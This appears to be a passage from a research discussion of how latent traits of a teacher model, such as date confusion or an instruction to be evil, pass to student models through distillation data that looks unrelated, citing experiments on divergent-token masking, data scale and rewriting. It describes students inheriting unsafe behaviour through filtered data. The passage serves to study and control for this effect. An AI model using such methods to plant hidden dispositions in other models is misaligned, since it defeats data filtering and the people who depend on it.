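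This is the closest published version of the missing arm, since the two teachers share a base model and differ mainly in the trained disposition. Its result also means that selecting Gemini answers that show no visible date confusion might not be enough, so the experimenter should alter the teacher itself where possible.

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens at which the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss cut Granite's 23-point gap to under 10 points, while leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. A Qwen2.5 student's gap fell less, from 28 points to 20. The effect was weaker when the teachers were based on a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost no difference in that case.

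In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the same kind of control into their measure. They pair each teacher that has a trait with a matched teacher that lacks it, apply the same prompts and filters to both, and compare a student trained on each by subtracting the control student's score from the other's. In one test, a teacher told to be evil produced only restricted, unrelated text. Students trained on 10,000 examples of it gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time, and those trained on 40,000 did so 33.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the control. A small trial could therefore understate how much of a trait a teacher's answers would pass on in full-scale training.

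Having another model rewrite the original answers would be a simpler but less reliable way to remove the trait. When Tang and Yen tried this, the difference between students of the original teachers remained, and the rewriting model sometimes introduced new shifts.
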